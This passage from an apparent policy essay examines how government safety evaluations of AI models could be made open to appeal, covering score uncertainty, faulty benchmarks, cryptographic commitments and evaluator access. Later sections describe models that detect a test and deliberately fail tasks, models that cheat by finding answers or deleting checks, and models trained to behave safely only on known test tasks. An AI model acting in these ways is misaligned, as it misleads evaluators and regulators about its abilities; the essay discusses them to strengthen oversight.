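De Mooy is mainly concerned with reviews before release, like those under Executive Order 14409. She would publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review while keeping the tests classified. Export controls on encryption worked this way for decades, with public limits on key length and secret methods of assessment. Each review would have to end in one of five ways:

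- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length while officials get more evidence
- restriction under a named legal authority

Officials would have to give written reasons for their decision, based on published standards. The developer would also get an explanation of the evidence, with narrow redactions for national security, and could appeal to a different government authority. If the review period ran out without a decision, the developer could release the model.

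A closed list would have forced officials to name their legal authority for the Fable 5 order. It would also make it harder to disguise an informal request to wait as a developer's free choice. OpenAI's agreement to limit its release in June would have had to be listed as a limited deployment, with reasons OpenAI could dispute.

The value of the appeal depends on how much of the test the reviewer can see. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, warns that agencies could start to favour suppliers that have gone through the secret review. A company that lost a contract could challenge the published terms, but perhaps not the classified benchmark behind them. She proposes a public standard with a classified annex, and accredited assessors outside the government. An appeal body would also need to see the annex, or it could do little more than check that officials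 had completed the correct paperwork.

When release is the default, a model can be released at the end of the review period unless officials act, so delay no longer keeps it off the market. Suppose Kestrel is still unreleased and the evaluator reports the score of 40 on day 28 of a 30-day review. Under an open-ended review, officials could hold the model for months without defending the result. Under De Mooy's rule, they would have two days to choose a fixed delay or a restriction and explain why. That is enough time to send the developer the marked answers but perhaps not to resolve a dispute about them, so a short, fixed delay would be the sensible choice.

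The rule could also reward a developer for stalling. If the developer took three weeks to give evaluators working access, they would have only nine days left to test the model. The law could prevent this by counting the days from when the evaluators confirm that they have everything they need, with a deadline for that confirmation so that they could not stall either.

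## How an AI evaluation could be made open to challenge

A right of appeal would help Kestrel's developer only if somebody could find the 28 attacks the software marked wrongly. That depends on what the evaluator recorded during the test and who may see those records. Eisai needed only a working copy of a spreadsheet, but an AI score is harder to check because it comes from running a model whose answers vary, often on another company's computers, and then marking what the model did.

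### What a developer needs to recompute a score

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators keep full logs of the model's answers and of the marking. They should also record the model version, the company that ran it, the exact version of the test code and every setting. A developer disputing a result would need most of this:

| Record | Why it matters |
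|---|---|
| Model version and provider | Two providers can run the same model differently, for example in a compressed form that scores lower |
| Prompts | Clearer instructions can prevent misunderstandings and refusals |
| Tools and computing resources | A model may fail because its computer ran out of memory |
| Sampling settings and number of attempts | More reasoning usually raises the score, and so does counting the best of several attempts |
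| Safeguards | A model that refuses a task fails it, even if it has the ability |
| Transcripts | They show whether the model solved the task, refused, crashed or cheated |
| Grading rules | Strict marking rejects valid answers, and lax marking accepts incomplete ones |
| Threshold | The same score can lead to a restriction under one rule and not under another |

Some of these effects are large. A model that solves a task in 30% of its attempts will solve it at least once in five attempts about 83% of the time, so the number of attempts could by itself determine whether a developer may sell its model.

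Computing resources can also affect scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran one Claude model on the same programming tasks and changed only the limits on its computer. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes, and the rest came from methods that need a lot of memory. A test of hacking ability may be more realistic with looser limits, since a criminal can rent a bigger computer. But a developer can't make or answer that argument unless it knows which limits the evaluator used.

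Even with the full record, a developer that reran the test would rarely get exactly the same score. Models can answer differently each time, even when the evaluator turns off deliberate randomness. A rerun therefore supports the original score if the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Marking the saved transcripts again is a more exact check, because the answers are fixed.

### A score of 54% against a limit of 50%

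Suppose a government restricts any model that passes at least half of a 200-task hacking test. An invented model called Osprey passes 108:

score = 108 ÷ 200 = 54%

standard error = √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

95% interval = 54 ± (1.96 × 3.5) ≈ 47% to 61%

The interval reflects how Osprey's score would have varied a little if the evaluator had chosen 200 other tasks of the same kind. Because the interval includes 50%, the test doesn't show whether Osprey would pass half of all such tasks. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation department, proposes reporting an interval for almost every evaluation.

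The rule should also specify who gets the benefit of the doubt when the interval includes 50%. If officials could restrict a model only when the whole interval was above 50%, they would need at least 114 passes, and Osprey would stay on the market. If they restricted every model unless the whole interval was below 50%, 87 passes would be enough to restrict it. For any score from 87 to 113, the outcome depends on which rule the government chose. A longer test would narrow this range, but it would need about 600 tasks for a score of 54% to be clearly above 50%.

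The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks were really 20 tasks, each in ten nearly identical versions, the standard error could be as high as 11 points. NIST's *New Report*, on statistical models for AI evaluation, warns that common methods can rely on unstated assumptions and give inaccurate estimates of uncertainty.

Now suppose the developer gets the transcripts and the grading rules. It finds that the software recorded a pass whenever Osprey printed "access gained", and that Osprey printed this 12 times without breaking into anything. The correct score is 96 ÷ 200 = 48%, which is below the limit. The developer can win this argument without statistics because the evaluator broke its own grading rules.

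But the developer had no reason to look for mistakes among the 92 failures. If the evaluator checks them and finds five successful attacks that the software missed, the score rises to 101 ÷ 200 = 50.5%, and the restriction stands. An appeal body should therefore have someone mark all 200 answers again, not just the ones the developer disputes.

### A correct score that measures the wrong thing

The developer might instead accept every mark and dispute the tasks. Suppose 120 of them told the model which part of the program contained the flaw, and the other 80 gave no hint:

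| Type of task | Passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| With a hint | 96 of 120 | 80% |
| Without a hint | 12 of 80 | 15% |
| All tasks | 108 of 200 | 54% |

The developer could argue that real attackers have to find the flaw themselves, so 15% is the better measure of danger. The evaluator could answer that attackers often get a hint, because when a company patches its software, everyone can see where the flaw was, and many customers install the patch late.

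Both arguments are reasonable, and marking the answers again would not settle them. The two sides would need other evidence, such as how often people break into a realistic practice network with and without Osprey's help. They would also need to know what the government meant to prevent. If it was worried about attacks on known flaws, the tasks with hints are the relevant ones, and Osprey's 80% is well over the limit.

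This kind of challenge needs less secret information than the first. The developer could make it with a general description of the tasks and the pass rate for each type of task, without seeing any of the questions.

### How many tests are faulty

Audits of published tests suggest that mistakes like these are common. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used widely to compare models. Each problem asks a model to repair some software, and automatic tests check the repair. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently, with at least six engineers on each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

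- In 35.5%, the tests rejected correct repairs because they demanded details that were not in the instructions. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the model had no way of knowing it needed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that nobody had asked for. One set of tests covered three faults in a program, but the instructions described only one.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

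OpenAI chose to audit problems that its model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, although the unaudited problems may have faults too.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem and its official solution when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited that test too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

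Some of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro favoured the models, because the tests were too weak to detect incomplete repairs. The best models had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the sound ones could account for at most 70 points of that score, so at least 10 points must have come from broken tasks.

The problem extends beyond programming. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 sets of tests. The agent reported major problems in 25.7% of the tasks overall, 13.2% of those in mathematics and 42.2% of those in safety tests. About half of the problems it found in safety tests concerned the marking. These figures are less certain than OpenAI's because the auditor was an AI model. Wang and colleagues checked its findings on one test against 21 faults that the maintainers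 had fixed independently. The agent had found 14 of them, and 10 of its 24 reports did not clearly match any of the fixes, though some of those 10 may still have been real faults.

An appeal body could borrow a classification from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), which sorts apparent mistakes by source. In a model error, the question and the official answer are sound and the model is wrong. In a grader error, the model is right but the marker rejects its answer, perhaps because an equation is written in a different form. In a benchmark error, the question or the official answer is faulty. A new marker can correct a grader error, but a benchmark error will remain after careful re-marking until someone with the right expertise questions the task itself.

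### The problem with showing developers the test

The main objection to disclosing the tasks, as with the NSA's benchmark, is that a developer could train its next model on them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that a developer could train a model to behave safely only on those tasks. The evaluator would therefore have to replace the tasks after every dispute, which might take experts months.

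This is a good reason not to publish the tasks or hand them all to the developer. But other people can check a test without the developer seeing it. ISED distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, what they can share with trusted bodies such as governments, and what a developer needs to repair a weakness. A developer may also have seen the tasks already. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that an evaluator that tests a model on its owner's servers sends every question to the owner in readable form. The evaluator has to trust any promise the owner makes not to keep a copy.

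### Publishing a fingerprint of the test

An evaluator can prove that it didn't change a secret test after seeing the results. It uses a cryptographic hash, which works as a fingerprint for a computer file. A common method called SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same one. The evaluator would proceed like this:

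1. It puts the tasks, grading rules and threshold in a file, and adds some random characters so that nobody can use the fingerprint to confirm a guess about the contents.
2. It publishes the file's hash before the test.
3. It runs the test and keeps the file secret.
4. If the developer challenges the result, the evaluator gives the file to an independent reviewer, who calculates the hash again and compares it with the published one.

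If the published hash matches the files disclosed later, the evaluator did not swap the tasks, tighten the marking or lower the threshold after publishing it. A match does not show whether the tasks were good, whether the evaluator used them, or whether it marked the answers correctly. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of calculations in medical physics, uses this method, with one published hash that fixes the values in 1,200 hidden questions and others that fix the wording and the marking software.

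A similar method can bind the developer. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes how a company could publish a commitment to a secret model during an audit. Customers could later demand mathematical proof that their answers came from that model and not a replacement.

An evaluator might also publish a small sample of its tasks to show that they are sound, but it could pick the best ones. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a proposed way to prevent this. The evaluator makes a fingerprint of each item and registers the fingerprints with several independent servers. A random number from a public network, which produces a new one every three seconds, then determines which items the evaluator must reveal. The evaluator can't know the number when it registers the fingerprints, so it can't arrange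 for the bad items to stay hidden.

Suppose each of Osprey's 200 items contains the task, the answer and the mark, and the evaluator must reveal 20 chosen at random. If 12 marks are wrong, the sample has about a 73% chance of including at least one of them. But an evaluator could cheat by secretly registering five versions of the same test and showing only the one with the best sample, which would raise its chance of showing no wrong marks from 27% to about 80%. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues had described a similar trick with repeated random draws. Karamuk and colleagues prevent it by allowing only one registration under a name that everyone agrees on in advance. This works if at least one of the required servers is honest and someone checks with all of them.

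Random samples are better for judging the general quality of a test than for settling Osprey's case. One wrong mark among 20 would show that the marking was unreliable, but not whether the true score was above or below 50%.

### Independent experts and fresh tasks

The most direct way to find the 12 mistakes is to give the full record to an independent expert who agrees to keep it secret, as American courts do with protective orders. The expert could re-mark every answer and report the new score without revealing the tasks. She could also judge whether the tasks suited their purpose, which a fingerprint can't show.

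This works only if the record is complete and the expert is competent and impartial. A hash of the logs, published when the test ends, would show that nobody edited them later, but not that the evaluator saved everything. Suitable experts may also be scarce, since many people who understand these tests work for AI companies or have advised them.

Another possibility is to retest the model on new tasks. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) suggests creating a new random test after each model arrives, so that nobody can have trained on it. It acknowledges that this is demanding and describes an easier option, similar to American college entrance exams, which everyone takes on a few fixed dates. How hard it is to make new tests depends on the subject. *MedPhysBench* generates its questions from a secret key, so if the questions leak, a new key produces a new set, but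 nobody can yet produce 200 realistic attacks on hospital computers as easily.

A retest shows whether the first score depended on the particular tasks. It won't reveal a mistake that affects both tests, such as marking software that always accepts the words "access gained". A developer that can keep demanding retests may also get the low score it wants by chance. If Osprey would pass 54% of all such tasks, it has about an 11% chance of scoring below 50% on any one test of 200 tasks, and about a 45% chance of doing so at least once in five tests.

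Officials should therefore decide in advance how many retests to allow and how to combine the results. If Osprey passes 108 of 200 tasks in the first test and 97 of 200 in the second, the second score is 48.5%, but the combined score is 205 ÷ 400 = 51.25%. Combining the scores makes sense if both tests were sound. If the first test had serious marking errors, the evaluator should correct them before combining the scores, or discard that test.

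### Testing inside a sealed computer

A developer may be as reluctant to hand over its model as the evaluator is to hand over its tasks. Trask and colleagues tested a way to avoid this problem with a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the company running it can't read the contents. The chips also produce a signed fingerprint of the software inside. The developer and the evaluator each check the fingerprint, upload their secret material and approve the code. The enclave then runs the test and releases the result.

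In the pilot, AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety questions that no model had seen before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also tested the model on its own private questions. The method protected both sides' secrets, but AVERI still had to trust Google, which it knew and accepted. Google owned the model and the cloud service, and its systems signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it.

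A well-designed enclave can give both sides good evidence that the agreed software ran and that the questions stayed secret, but it can't show that the questions were valid or the marks correct. If the developer sees only the final score, it has less chance of finding a mistake than before, so an independent expert would still need to review the answers. The method also has practical limits. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing power, and the largest models would need many connected machines.

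A simpler arrangement is for a public body to run the test itself. In July, NIST announced a voluntary programme that tests models on hidden data in its own isolated environment, which requires developers to trust NIST's staff rather than a chip.

### The developer may know more than the evaluator

Ruth Hale knew how much help she needed with eating, but the state held the formula, the weights and everyone else's data. An AI developer often knows more than its evaluator. It has the model, the training data and its own test results, and it can rerun a test thousands of times. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define three levels of access that a developer could give an outside evaluator:

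- **AL1:** The evaluator can put questions to the model and read its answers, and gets basic information about how the developer built and tested it.
- **AL2:** The evaluator can also see some of the model's internal calculations and train it further, and gets details such as the methods behind the developer's own tests.
- **AL3:** The evaluator can examine and alter the model's internal workings, and gets the developer's full test reports.

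More access can correct both underestimates and overestimates of a model's abilities. Further training may bring out an ability that the model did not show in ordinary tests, and knowing how the developer ran its own tests may explain a score that looks too high. More access also increases the risk of leaks, which Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage with the kinds of controls other industries use.

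Evaluators also need time. A code of practice under the EU AI Act calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. A developer that gave its evaluator only five days should not be able to overturn the result by arguing that the test was superficial. Developers should also keep the tested version available, since nobody can replicate a score on a model that has changed.

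The evaluator and the developer should therefore both have to disclose their evidence. If Osprey's developer could demand the evaluator's transcripts while hiding its own, it could point out the 12 mistakes and say nothing about an internal test in which Osprey scored 70%. Requiring any developer that appeals to submit its relevant test results would make such an omission harder.

### A model can behave differently in a test

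A model may also detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to report any sign of this in the model's written reasoning, but warns that a model may detect a test without writing anything about it. If Osprey detected the test and failed 30 tasks that it could have solved, the corrected score of 48% would understate the danger even though it followed the marking rules.

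Models, like people, can behave differently during an assessment, but a model is easier to check because an evaluator can copy it and give it the same task twice, once in a form that looks like an exam and once as ordinary office work. A large difference between the two scores would be good evidence that the test was misleading. Equal scores would be weaker evidence that the test was sound, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

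A score can also be too high because the model cheated. It might find the answers online or delete a check it was failing. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes using AI tools to search transcripts for cheating. Developers and evaluators may disagree about what counts, especially in a hacking test, where finding an unexpected way in is part of the skill. The grading rules should define cheating before the test, and the published fingerprint should cover those rules.

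### Who would contest a pass

Hale had a strong reason to look for a mistake, because it had reduced her care by 16 hours a week. A developer whose model wrongly passes a safety test has no such reason, and the members of the public who might suffer from the mistake probably don't know about it.

Most of the faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified made models look less able than they were. A developer advertising its model's programming skills would complain about such faults. In a test for dangerous abilities, the same kind of fault would make a model look safer, and a developer that wanted to release the model would have no reason to object.

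Somebody else therefore needs a way to challenge a pass. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes that affected groups should have a collective right to contest AI systems. For a safety certificate, a hospital association might be able to request independent marking, without needing to see the tasks, if it showed that similar software had misjudged other models. Officials would need a minimum standard of evidence, since a competitor could otherwise use repeated challenges to delay a rival's release.

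One successful challenge can help many people. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that contesting a single decision can uncover errors throughout a system. If Osprey's developer proves that the marking software accepts the words "access gained", the evaluator should check every other model the software marked, including those whose developers were happy with their scores.

### How much disclosure is enough

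Legal scholars disagree about how much of an automated decision the government has to reveal. Coglianese and Lehr (2018) argue in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* that explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning can be enough. For Osprey, officials could say that they test hacking ability with 200 tasks, that software marks the results, and that they restrict models that pass at least half. If officials also gave the pass rates for tasks with and without hints, people could dispute the test's validity, but they couldn't use this information to find the 12 wrong marks.

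The law professor Danielle Citron proposed in 2008 that automated government systems keep audit trails of the facts and rules behind each decision. In an AI evaluation, the transcripts and grading logs would serve that purpose. Kroll and his colleagues argued that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, and that cryptographic methods can show that an agency followed its rules without revealing them. Such methods could expose an evaluator who changed the threshold, but they would not show whether the rules themselves were good.

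Coglianese and Lehr's position is easier to defend when a score is far from the threshold. If Osprey had passed only 20 of the 200 tasks, 12 wrong marks would not change the outcome, and reviewing all the transcripts would usually be a waste of money. With 108 passes, the same 12 marks determine whether its developer may sell the model. Giving everyone a general description, and having independent experts do a full review only when a plausible error could change the decision, would cost much less than fully reviewing every test.

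The law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban support a right to contest AI decisions, including those made by private companies, and have studied how to design such a right. They distinguish procedures that set out exact steps in advance from those that let an official decide later what fairness requires. Exact steps suit marking errors. For example, the procedure could require someone independent to mark all the answers within five days of a request. A dispute over whether hacking tasks should include hints needs someone with the time and authority to judge what the test is for.
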